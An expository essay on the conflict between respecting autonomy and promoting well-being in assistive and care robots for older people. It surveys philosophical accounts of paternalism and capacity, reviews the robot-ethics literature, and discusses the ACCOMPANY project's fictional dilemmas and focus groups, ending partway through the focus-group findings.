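# Autonomy and well-being in robot ethics, and how they conflict in assistive robotics

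## Autonomy, well-being and paternalism: the ideas needed

Assistive robots help people with daily life, health or company. Most of their users are old, ill or disabled. Robot ethicists, who study how people ought to design and use robots, want these machines above all to respect the user's autonomy and promote the user's well-being. One action often does both, but sometimes the two goals require opposite actions.

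Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone with a small mobile robot and likes to cook standing up. When its camera detects that she is swaying, the robot tells her to sit down because she might fall. She keeps chopping onions, and a minute later it tells her again. She knows she is unsteady, but she has cooked on her feet for sixty years and wants the robot to be quiet. If it stops warning her, she may break a hip, but if it continues, she has a machine nagging her in her own kitchen.

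Falls are a real danger to older people. The National Safety Council, in *Older Adult Falls*, counted 43,020 deaths from preventable falls among Americans aged 65 and over in 2024, and more than one in four older Americans reports a fall each year. The robot is plausible too, since *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) presents a robot that leads older people through tests of frailty and fall risk on its own and measures how they do.

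Assistive robots help mainly through physical contact or through social interaction, a distinction David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić drew in *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (2005). *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) places robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons in the physical group. The social group includes robots that keep people company or encourage them to exercise and take their medicine. The kitchen robot is a social one, and it interferes with what its user wants to do even though it cannot push anyone into a chair.

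### Autonomy and what it is not

Autonomy is a person's capacity to set their own goals and make their own decisions, and their claim to have those decisions respected. This definition combines two of the meanings that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished: the capacity to govern oneself, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself.

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the usual requirements for self-government into competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception. Authenticity means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's own if they also want it to move them to act. An addict who craves a drug but hates the craving fails this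 test, while the woman in the kitchen passes because she would stand by her wish to cook on her feet if asked. Critics reply that this second desire may itself come from pressure or habit, so it would need a further desire to endorse it, and so on without end. The dispute is still open, but it matters less for care than it might seem. Christman also distinguishes ideal autonomy, which few people ever reach, from a basic kind that most adults must have on any plausible theory, and people don't have to reach the ideal for others to owe their decisions respect.

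Freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are the person's own. If the robot locked the stove, the woman would lose some freedom but would still want to cook. If it instead quoted inflated accident figures at her for months until she no longer wanted to cook, she would be as free to cook as before, but the robot would have damaged her autonomy.

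In care, the relevant sense of independence is the ability to carry out one's decisions without help from others. Philosophers also use the word to mean freedom from manipulation, which causes confusion. A man who cannot move his arms but decides what he eats, when he eats and who feeds him is autonomous without being independent. A robot can therefore increase someone's independence while reducing their autonomy, if it helps them do every task without other people but on a timetable they did not choose.

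The remaining confusion comes from engineering. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* reports that the International Organization for Standardization describes robots as machines that perform tasks "autonomously" to some extent, without human intervention. This refers to a level of automation, which is how much of the task the robot does without the user's input. It has no fixed relation to anybody's autonomy. For example, a user may be able to silence a highly automated robot permanently with one word but have no way to switch off a simple alarm.

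### Relational autonomy

Some feminist philosophers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to involve admiring the self-made man who needs no one. Others reworked the ideal as relational autonomy, the view that people develop and exercise autonomy through relationships and social conditions. Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, distinguishes a causal version from a constitutive one. On the causal version, parents, teachers and friends help a person become able to govern their life; Jennifer Nedelsky says that what makes people autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships". On the constitutive version, certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person under someone else's total control lacks it whatever their state of mind.

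For anyone who depends on care, the relational account is more realistic than the picture of the self-made man. It also draws attention to a problem that older accounts can miss, which is that people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster illustrates this with the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides it never wanted them. A woman whose family and robot have spent two years telling her to sit down may sincerely say that she prefers her chair. Relational theorists disagree about whether that preference is her own. But the more readily theorists discount preferences formed under pressure, the easier it becomes for others to override people in the name of their true wishes. Uma Narayan, who wants to limit state interference with people's choices, therefore counts any adult's choice as autonomous if the adult is neither seriously impaired nor coerced.

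### Who can decide, and about what

Respect for a decision presupposes someone able to make it. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The idea comes from medicine, where it grew up with informed consent, and legal tests of it differ between countries. Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, set out four abilities on which nearly all theorists agree:

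- **Choice:** the person can express a decision, in words or by some other sign.
- **Understanding:** they grasp the relevant facts. The woman knows that she sways and that a fall could break her hip.
- **Appreciation:** they believe that the facts apply to them. Hawkins and Charland describe a confused patient with gangrene who could repeat her surgeons' warning and went on talking about what she would do once her feet had healed.
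- **Reasoning:** they can weigh risks against benefits and reach a conclusion.

Doctors once judged whether a person was capable of making decisions in general. They now assess capacity separately for each decision, for reasons that apply equally to everyday decisions at home. Some decisions are harder than others, so someone who cannot follow the terms of a mortgage may still be able to decide whether to stand or sit. A person's capacity also varies. A drug may cloud the mind for a few hours, and a person with moderate dementia may be more confused among strangers. A single general judgement would take away choices that the person can still make. A diagnosis therefore does not by itself prove that someone lacks capacity. Nor does an unwise choice, because if disagreeing with the doctor counted as evidence of incapacity, patients would have the right to decide only when they agreed with the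 doctor.

One dispute about decision-making capacity bears directly on safety. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that the required level of ability should rise with the harm a mistake would do, so a patient might have the capacity to accept a life-saving treatment but not to refuse it. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that the assessment is meant to let a competent patient accept or refuse treatment. Hawkins and Charland illustrate the difficulty with a cookery student who gets nine omelettes in ten right. Her skill stays the same when her place at chef school depends on the next one. The sliding standard does look more like a measure of protection than of ability, and anyone who adopts it for a robot's user should admit that.

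A person's wishes still matter after they are found to lack capacity. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan for them. On her view, carers should help them pursue what they value.

### What makes a life go well

Well-being is how well a person's life is going for that person. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats health as at most one part of it, though in everyday speech the word mostly means health. A fall-prevention robot measures how much a person sways, which is far from measuring how well their life is going. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and these differ in what they imply the robot should do.

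Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are, and in his spirit one can write the robot's problem as a small sum. Let *r* be the amount by which a prompt lowers the chance of a fall, *L* the suffering that a fall would bring, *B* the pleasure in cooking that the prompt costs her, and *A* the annoyance it causes. The prompt does her good if

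*r* × *L* > *B* + *A*.

The first prompt of the day may well pass, because *L* is very large. The fiftieth fails, because a woman who has ignored forty-nine prompts will ignore one more, so *r* is close to zero, and *A* has been growing all morning. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user any pleasant experience while they did nothing real. Many people would refuse to plug in, even if they considered only their own good. If they are right, a robot that kept the woman contentedly in her chair could still make her life worse.

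Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The simplest version counts only present desires. The woman wants to cook on her feet, so on this version the robot should stay quiet. But present desires are a poor guide, as in Crisp's example of a furious teenager holding a gun to his own head. Later versions count desires over a whole life and give priority to those about its general shape. The woman may want to stay in her own home even more than she wants to cook on her feet, and a broken hip could force her to leave, so the robot now has a reason to speak. A further version counts what she would want if she had all the facts, so it matters whether anyone has told her the real odds. Crisp objects to all these versions with a point from Aristotle, that people want things because they think them good, and do not think them good merely because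 they want them.

Objective list theories hold that several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a life and do not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. The robot has a reason to persist if the list includes health, and a reason to leave her at the counter if it includes skilled activity. Critics call such lists elitist because they can count something as good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is that the goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them.

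A list may also include autonomy itself; John Stuart Mill held that something close to it is "one of the elements of well-being". The conflict would then remain, but within well-being, between her safety and her running her own life. More importantly, Crisp warns that none of these theories, by itself, directly implies anything about what others may do, so one can be certain that sitting down is best for her and still hold that nobody may make her sit.

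Better design can sometimes remove the need to choose between autonomy and well-being. In *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults*, Antony, Jeon and colleagues (2025) include walking and gait correction among the uses of a wearable robot. Such a robot would help an older person stay on her feet instead of telling her to sit down.

### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will, for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers a stricter analysis. X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, without Y's consent, and only because X believes that doing so will improve Y's welfare or otherwise serve Y's good.

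In the kitchen example, each condition affects whether an act is paternalistic. A first warning informs the woman without interfering. Locking the stove plainly interferes, and the fiftieth warning, after she has asked for silence, lies somewhere between. If she set up the warnings herself and still wants them, she has consented. If a care company keeps them running to protect itself from lawsuits, the act is not paternalistic, but that hardly makes it better. The condition about belief fits people more easily than machines, so the natural candidates for X are the people who programmed the robot and those who chose its settings. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that families often manage the setup in private homes.

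Mill supplied the classic test case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist, in Feinberg's term, permits stopping him by force to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he knows and wants to cross. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) states the soft paternalist's principle that interference is justifiable only where the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold the man back even if he knows. Soft paternalism lets the robot interrupt the woman once to check that she has noticed the swaying, but only hard paternalism could justify interfering further after she has answered.

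Mill opposed interfering with competent adults for their own good. In the 1972 article *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments for this position in Mill's work. The first is utilitarian: interference does more harm than good, especially because outsiders misjudge what is good for someone else. Dworkin points out that this argument can support only a presumption against interference, since the outsider may sometimes be right. The second argument rests on the value of free choice itself. In Mill's words, a man's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". Followers of Kant go further and object that overruling an adult uses that person as a mere means to their own good.

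Sarah Conly replies in *Against Autonomy* (2012) that ordinary human reasoning is biased, so people who want to be healthy regularly choose what makes them ill. A rule that removes the bad option, she argues, helps them get what they want. Christman partly agrees, because a blanket ban on paternalism is hard to defend if the ability to judge one's own good comes in degrees. He adds that overriding someone who can still reflect and choose shows them less respect, even when the interference is justified. Conly's argument is strongest for seat belts, where nearly everyone shares the goal and many misjudge the means. It is much weaker for the woman in the kitchen, who may judge the risk correctly and care more about cooking.

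### Nudges, and the four principles of medical ethics

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler tool, the nudge, which changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or making it burdensome. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. The robot might leave a high stool beside the counter and say nothing. Sunstein also counts reminders and warnings as nudges, though a reminder repeated every minute arguably stops being one because it makes standing up burdensome.

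Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism. Dworkin doubts that it is all paternalism, since a warning label interferes with nobody's liberty. He takes the objections to nudging more seriously: people often do not know that they are being nudged, many nudges exploit flaws in reasoning, and some look like manipulation. He suggests a narrower test, under which a nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence on learning of it and the nudge would then stop working. Some nudges still work when people know about them. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, default options worked as well when people knew that someone had chosen the default for its effectiveness. By Dworkin's test, the stool probably does not limit autonomy.

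Robot ethicists have borrowed the vocabulary of medical ethics for such conflicts. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice (the fair distribution of benefits and burdens). They do not rank them. In a later edition, which Thaddeus Pope quotes in a chapter on paternalism, they hold that beneficence sometimes gives good reason to restrict even an autonomous action. In the case of the woman in the kitchen, respect for autonomy conflicts with beneficence, so the designer still has to decide how often the robot should speak.

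## How robot ethics understands the two values

An engineer programming the kitchen robot needs more exact instructions than "respect her autonomy" and "promote her well-being". A robot that orders a taxi before its owner asks may be helping him or taking over his decisions, and one that prevents falls may improve a life or merely lengthen it. Writers on robot ethics have tried to define both values precisely enough to design for, but they disagree about each.

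### Automation and the user's autonomy

Handing a decision to a machine seems to take it away from a person, so every increase in a robot's level of automation seems to reduce the user's autonomy. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls have raised this worry about AI in general. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, shows why it is plausible with the example of Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller may be at risk of a heart attack. The operator still chooses whether to send an ambulance. If the service let Corti send one, the operator would no longer make that decision.

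Formosa denies that this trade-off always holds. He imagines Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and wants a cup of tea while she reads a novel. Her robot makes the tea and finds its own way across the room to her. A remote-controlled robot would give Sally more control over the route, but she would have to stop reading to steer it. The more automated robot leaves her freer to do what she wants, because the decisions she hands over matter less to her than the ones she gains.

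Designers can specify how much control the user keeps over a robot's decisions. Formosa borrows three labels for this, which can apply to different functions of the same robot. It might give advice about clothes only when the user asks (opt in), call the emergency services after a fall unless the user cancels within ten seconds (opt out), and send its location to the manufacturer whatever the user wants (no way out). The labels alone are not enough to determine whether the user has gained or lost autonomy. Sally has no way out of the robot's choice of route but loses no autonomy, while someone who opts in to advice may come to accept every suggestion without thinking.

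The effect on the person matters more, and Formosa lists three ways a robot can enlarge autonomy and five ways it can shrink it. First, a robot can change which goals a person can achieve. Sally gains one, and so does Sam, a businessman whose robot picks his shirt and tie and books his taxi, leaving him time to read before a meeting. But a robot that screens phone calls by its own estimate of the caller's importance takes away the user's choice of whom to talk to. Formosa counts this as a loss even if the user asked for the service and the robot chooses well.

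A robot can also affect the skills and attitudes that self-government requires, such as critical reflection and self-trust. An encouraging robot might build up a user's confidence, but the evidence for this is thin. Formosa cites a review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies and some signs of less agitation, anxiety and loneliness. He himself infers from this that robots could improve self-esteem. But a person who lets a robot make most decisions may lose both the habit of deciding and the confidence to do it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has described a similar loss of moral skills.

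Robots can also affect how authentic a user's choices are. Formosa suggests that a robot could detect extreme emotion in a user who gives a drastic command and delay the command until the user has calmed down. But a robot can also make choices less authentic, because people who feel watched censor themselves, and a seller could use the robot to exploit users' insecurities. Delaying the command is an awkward example of increasing autonomy, because it also interferes with the user. A soft paternalist could accept a short delay to check that the user means it, but the designer would have to specify when the delay ends.

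The other two dangers have no matching benefit on the list. First, relying on a robot makes autonomy more fragile. A faulty software update may leave Sally without tea, and she now depends on a profit-seeking company where she might have depended on friends. Second, people can use a robot to disrespect its owner. If its makers have it detect that the owner is depressed and use the moment to sell an upgrade, they treat the owner as a mere tool. Formosa considers this bad even if it causes no further harm.

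Sally's case refutes the claim that automation always reduces the user's autonomy. It is harder to turn into a design rule, because the argument depends on telling important decisions from unimportant ones. Sam thinks his choice of tie is unimportant, but a retired tailor might not. In a care home where staff set the times for meals and bed, choosing a shirt may be one of the few decisions a resident has left. A designer therefore cannot draw up a list of trivial decisions and automate them for everyone, and users need to be able to take back control of an automated decision.

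### Volition and relationships

Self-determination theory, a widely used psychological theory of human motivation, defines autonomy as volition, which means acting in line with one's own values and interests. The theory treats autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, alongside competence and relatedness (being connected to others), and links the satisfaction of all three to well-being. On this account, whether a user endorses what happens matters more than how many decisions the user makes. A man who gladly leaves the robot's settings to his daughter therefore loses no autonomy, though he may lose a good deal if the robot forces him to manage alone.

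The theory appeals to design researchers partly because it provides ready-made questionnaires. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, warn against using it carelessly. They cite a review of 259 papers on computer games, which found that researchers mostly borrowed the theory's vocabulary and scales, and often mistook autonomy for control or choice. In care, questionnaires can also miss how pressure has changed what a person wants. The woman who has stopped wanting to cook after two years of warnings may report that she sits down willingly.

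Relational accounts of autonomy consider the people around the user as well as the user's state of mind. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, applies one to KOMPAÏ, a wheeled robot with a walking frame and a screen. It steadies frail people as they walk, connects them to their families by video and sends their medical data to staff. Each function lets them do more without a carer in the room. Li objects that each removes an occasion for company, because walking practice and daily checks gave people a chance to talk with a carer. Older people also often prefer to make decisions with others. Some dying patients, for example, choose to stay in hospital to spare their families. Li therefore wants robots that help residents, relatives and staff decide together.

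In 2019 Li interviewed five residents and eight caregivers at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, about what makes care good. They spoke of human bonds, attentiveness, respect and prompt help. The study is very small, and it supports a claim about good care better than a claim about what autonomy is. One answer even supports using robots. A resident who rang the bell in an emergency had waited at least ten minutes for someone to come, and a robot that helped at once would have been welcome. When decisions are shared, relatives can outvote the person whose life it is, so a robot that gathers everyone's opinion still needs a rule for what to do when the user disagrees with all the others.

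### Autonomy mistaken for independence

Disability scholars make the more basic complaint that designers say "autonomy" when they mean doing things without help. Jang and colleagues examined 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology, published between 2011 and 2025, and repeatedly found this usage. They trace it to an older view of what such technology is for. A 1988 US law defined assistive technology by its ability to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities", and researchers went on to measure success by the tasks people completed unaided.

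The critics reply that nobody is independent in this sense. The user of a powered wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs, so counting only human help as dependence leaves most of it out. People also don't always want to act unaided. Some wheelchair users have found that a device took more effort than it was worth and have preferred a carer to do the task. Jang and colleagues describe a smartwatch system whose designers hoped to promote children's autonomy by moving them from shared routines to managing by themselves. The system supported independence well but autonomy badly, because it reduced the parents' involvement even where children preferred their support.

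Jang and colleagues propose a new goal, "relational sovereignty", meaning the recognised power to choose between acting alone and acting with others, and to set the terms. A designer would then ask whether people get to decide, rather than whether they can do something. This is close to what philosophers already mean by autonomy, with more attention to whether institutions uphold the decision. The objection therefore applies to a misuse of the word rather than to the value itself. It also does not show how common the misuse is, because the 90 papers cover assistive technology in general and one author picked them from 605 for their conceptual richness.

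Independence still matters to autonomy, though less directly. Li uses the bioethicist Bart Collopy's 1988 distinction between decisional autonomy, the freedom to make choices, and executional autonomy, the freedom to carry them out. KOMPAÏ's walking frame restores some executional autonomy. Li adds that people who can never act on their wishes may also lose control over their decisions, so helping them act can protect their decisional autonomy.

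### Four measures of a good outcome

Researchers disagree at least as much about well-being. Suppose a care home buys a robot to lift a resident from her bed into her wheelchair. The robot never drops her, and she finds it less embarrassing than being lifted by strangers. She can get up when she likes, but the carer who used to lift her no longer comes in the morning.

The robot is a success in terms of health and safety. Managers can measure this by counting falls and bruises, and the robot also spares carers' backs. Much of the literature goes little further. Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021), in *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*, reviewed 56 publications and found that discussions of safety mostly concern physical injury and seem to leave out what a robot might add to a good life. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy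 and Vulnerability*, show that a robot whose only goal was protection would do best by stopping people from doing anything, because people who do less have fewer chances of getting hurt. They also ask what a robot should maximise instead, and find that years of life, happiness, satisfied preferences and pleasure all have supporters. After choosing one, the programmer must still decide how far into the future to count.

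Felt happiness also favours the lifting robot, since the resident likes it. Happiness is a practical target for design because residents can report it themselves, without anyone telling them what is good for them. Robert Sparrow's 2016 essay *Robots in Aged Care: A Dystopian Future?* challenges this target by imagining a future in which only robots care for the very old. Sparrow argues that this would be a dystopia even if the residents were happy, because they would lack respect and recognition, which he considers objective parts of a good life and which he says robots cannot give. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has some reason to agree. A hedonist can answer that a resident who feels no lack of recognition has lost nothing. The two sides disagree most when the happiness rests on a mistake, such as believing that a robot animal is alive.

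The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, measures what people are really able to do and be. Mark Coeckelbergh applied it to care technology in a 2010 article. Pareto Boada and colleagues describe the resulting test as whether the robot expands or restricts access to the basic capabilities that a worthy human life requires. For the resident, the answer depends on what happens after the lift. She gains movement and company if she can then join the others at breakfast, but she loses company if she sits alone in her wheelchair until noon. The approach considers options as well as outcomes, so it matters whether she could still ask for a carer, even if she never does.

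Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson, who also use the capability approach, expect robots to strengthen relationships by taking over tasks that strain them, such as help in the bathroom. Amanda Sharkey notes that a robot is never rude because it is tired or overworked, but she thinks older people who were looked after mostly by robots would miss human company and compassion.

Care ethicists are the most likely to call the lifting robot a failure, because they regard good care as a relationship whose value lies partly in how people carry it out. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, explain the disagreement by distinguishing goal-directed activities, whose point is a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, whose point lies largely in doing them. As transport, lifting means raising someone safely at the right angle, speed and force.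 As a practice, it also includes the carer making eye contact, checking the patient's condition and earning the trust that later makes the patient honest about her symptoms. The robot does the transport perfectly, but the patient loses this contact with the carer during the lift.

Aimee van Wynsberghe bases her standard for good care on the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto. A carer must be attentive, take responsibility, be competent, and allow the person to respond. Vallor adds that carers benefit too, because they learn empathy and the skills of care by caring. Unusually, a robot could therefore fail the relationship measure because of its effect on the staff. An obvious objection is that the resident finds being touched by strangers embarrassing, and it would be odd to insist that she put up with it so that someone else can learn empathy.

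Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe largely accept the complaint. They hold that both descriptions of lifting are legitimate, so an older person in her own home should decide which one applies to her. In effect, they use autonomy to settle a dispute about well-being. They limit this choice, since a nursing home cannot satisfy every preference and no robot should release someone over the side of a high balcony, even if she asks it to. They also warn that once a home has bought robots, economic pressure may leave nobody to lift the residents who would prefer a person.

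Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by dividing the task. Nurses who collect urine samples from children on chemotherapy risk exposure to toxic drugs that pass through the skin. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical robot that fetches the sample from the toilet, but only after a nurse confirms they are present, and then lets the nurse decide what happens next. The nurse avoids the danger and stays involved with the child. Lifting is harder to divide because transport and contact happen in the same movement.

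### Separate values, or one inside the other

Surveys of the field classify autonomy in different ways. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, analysed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people. They treated autonomy and beneficence as separate principles, along with non-maleficence, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it). They classified a passage as an opportunity if a robot promoted one of these principles, as a hazard if it violated one, and as an unsettled question if principles conflicted or the matter was unclear. They then grouped the results by whether they affected older people, carers and care facilities, or society.

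This produced 60 broad categories, and most themes appear as both opportunity and hazard. For instance, a robot can make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology. The confusion described earlier may partly explain why an independent lifestyle is listed among the opportunities for older people, while autonomous decision-making appears only among the hazards, as something that robots obstruct.

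Thirteen questions remained unsettled, including when, if ever, a robot should act without consent to protect someone, and who should decide for people with cognitive impairments. Leineweber and colleagues say that such questions require a ranking of values, which they do not offer because they set out only to describe the debate. The review covers the arguments well but is a poor guide to their strength, because the team did not assess the quality of the publications and a single reviewer analysed most of them. They searched in early 2023, so the review omits work from the nearly three years before its publication. They also caution that much of the debate, including many claims about quality of life, consists of hopes and fears without evidence.

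Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) use finer categories in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. They drew 235 passages from 43 papers, discussed the results with experts in ethics and philosophy, and arrived at 26 topics under eight values, which they built into a web tool for designers. Three of the eight values are autonomy, which covers only emotional attachment and manipulation; agency, which includes independence and freedom from physical force; and welfare, which includes safety. A designer who consulted only the entry on autonomy would therefore find nothing against a robot that physically restrains a competent person, which most medical ethicists would call a clear violation of autonomy. The sources are also narrow, since all 43 papers came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe.

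Pareto Boada and colleagues, by contrast, put autonomy under well-being. Autonomy was the third most common concern in the 56 publications they reviewed, with 21 mentions, after privacy with 26 and deception with 25. They grouped issues by whether they affect the individual, the practice of care or society, and placed autonomy with the individual. This grouping does not show that autonomy makes a life go better, a claim that needs other support, such as an objective list theory or the evidence behind self-determination theory.

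The choice affects how one argues about a robot that overrules its user. If the values are separate, a designer has to weigh them or rank them, as Tom Sorell and Heather Draper do when they put autonomy first among six values for a home robot. If autonomy is part of well-being, its loss already counts in the sum. Suppose the robot overrules the woman in the kitchen. Let *H* be what the intervention adds to the rest of her well-being, mainly through better health, and *A* what she loses by being overruled. The intervention is good for her only if

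*H* > *A*.

On this view, a company that shows its robot prevents falls has measured part of *H* but has not yet shown that the robot does its users good. Small interventions repeated all day will often fail the test, as the fiftieth prompt did. But the conflict remains, because when one brief interference would prevent a disabling injury, *H* may be far larger than *A* and the woman may still refuse.

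Autonomy can be a reason both for and against overruling the woman. A broken hip might put her in a nursing home where others run her day, so overruling her now could give her more control over her life in the long run. Collopy also distinguished between immediate and long-range autonomy. Li gives the example of a robot that stops a user from leaving a building. If the user cannot judge the danger, the robot may protect their autonomy, but it also takes away a free decision. Anyone who wanted to maximise the woman's autonomy over her lifetime would have to favour overruling her whenever the forecast was good enough.

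That conclusion treats autonomy only as a capacity and leaves out the claim to respect. A claim limits what other people may do, even when violating it would produce more of what it protects. Formosa accounts for this by listing disrespect separately from losses of skill or opportunity. Self-determination theory cannot justify the claim, because it bases the case for autonomy on an observed link with well-being. If a study found that residents flourished when robots overruled them, the theory would give no reason to stop the robots, but the residents could still object. Counting autonomy as part of well-being therefore corrects the estimate of what is good for the user but does not account for the claim to respect.

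## A home robot for older people and four disputes over its use

Designers who accept that users deserve respect still have to decide when a robot may act against their wishes. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper tried to settle this for one robot. They worked on the ethics of ACCOMPANY (Acceptable Robotics Companions for Ageing Years), an EU-funded research project, and proposed six values for the robot's design, ranking autonomy first. The project team then asked older people and carers to discuss four fictional disputes in which those values conflict.

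ACCOMPANY adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a touch-screen tray, for people who live alone and think clearly but are starting to lose strength and memory. It fetches and carries, gives reminders, connects video calls and detects falls. It learns its user's routine, so someone who wakes at nine gets a morning drink at nine, and it puts the user's orders ahead of a visitor's. But the project also aimed to help users keep or regain the ability to do things for themselves, which is sometimes a reason for the robot not to fetch the drink.

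### Six values, with autonomy on top

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, define the values as follows:

- **Autonomy:** being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
- **Independence:** being able to carry out one's goals without the permission, help or material resources of others.
- **Enablement:** having access to the means of realising one's goals and choices. In their later work the word refers to the process of gaining or regaining abilities that daily life requires, which is the sense that matters in the four disputes.
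- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- **Privacy:** being able to pursue one's goals unobserved.
- **Social connectedness:** seeing or talking to friends and loved ones regularly, and being able to meet strangers of one's own choosing safely.

All six are ordinary features of able-bodied adult life, and the case for putting autonomy first starts from that fact. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but he does not normally need her approval to see someone. A young person with a poor memory or a bad leg still makes their own decisions, including mistaken ones. Anyone who wants to treat an older person differently must therefore show that age has made them less able to run their own life. Sorell and Draper think cognitive impairment might show this, but frailty and ordinary forgetfulness do not.

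Sorell and Draper accept that a threat to life can outweigh autonomy. For instance, a robot should refuse to drop its user from a balcony, because it could not normally tell whether the user was competent to make the request. It may also sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. But they think it would be a mistake to conclude that safety is the supreme value, because many accidents do only minor harm, or harm that a person can tolerate and survive. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walking frame should be free to get up, as a younger adult would be. A fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, so the threshold for interfering depends on age. It must still be quite high, or a cautious safety policy could leave an older person with no autonomy. Users should therefore be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use a walking frame.

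This example is easier than most real cases because we already know that the outcome is bruises. A person who gets up without a frame risks anything from a bruise to a broken hip, and small risks add up. Suppose a man falls once a week, and one fall in a hundred leaves him unable to get up. The chance that this happens to him at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>52</sup>, or about 41%. Each decision to walk unaided looks reasonable even though the habit looks dangerous, and Sorell and Draper do not say whether a designer should judge the single decision or the habit.

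### Marie, Frank, Nina and Louis

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) describes the four disputes in full. In one, Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Several times a day the robot suggests that she walk with it to the window. She is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable, so she stays in her chair and has the robot bring her bottled water, although her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. She falsely tells the nurse that she is moving more. The robot respects Marie's autonomy by fetching the water, but refusing would support enablement and, if she then walked, her health and later independence. Showing the nurse the robot's records might help with treatment but would reduce Marie's privacy somewhat.

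Frank, who is 89 and frail, uses the robot about once a month to talk with a childhood friend about fishing, which cheers him up for days. The friend is in poor health, and Frank's daughter worries that he may die. She wants the robot to encourage Frank to join an online fishing forum, but Frank says he is too old to make new friends. The robot would respect his autonomy by leaving him alone, but prompting him could increase his social connectedness. Sorell and Draper's definition of social connectedness partly supports Frank, because it covers strangers a person can choose to meet, and he chooses not to meet the people on the forum.

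Nina, who is 70, has been irritable since a stroke two years ago. Her daughter dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her, though she is usually polite to her friends. Somebody has programmed her robot to withhold help until she says please and thank you, and she insists on having this changed. Obeying her would serve her autonomy, and also her safety if she needs something urgently. Withholding help is meant to serve social connectedness by keeping her on good terms with the people she relies on.

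Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but after a recent fall he lay on the floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent several days in bed. His daughters-in-law, who already cook, clean and do laundry for him, took turns to sit with him and then discovered that he plays online poker through the robot and often loses. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame, and they want the robot to block the poker site and alert them whenever he falls. The frame and the alerts are meant to keep him safe, but leaving the alerts off would protect his autonomy and privacy. Leaving the poker site open would also protect his autonomy, at some risk to his savings.

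### How older people and carers settled the disputes

The project held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that nine groups consisted of older people (55 participants), six of informal carers such as relatives and friends (30), and six of paid carers (38). Facilitators ran the groups in the local language using a shared guide.

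Most participants treated the disputes as practical problems and looked for a compromise. Suggestions included letting Frank get a "taste" of the forum before rejecting it, and letting Marie choose when to walk so that she did not miss her favourite programme. One French participant proposed something closer to a trick, which was to pretend to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum by accident.

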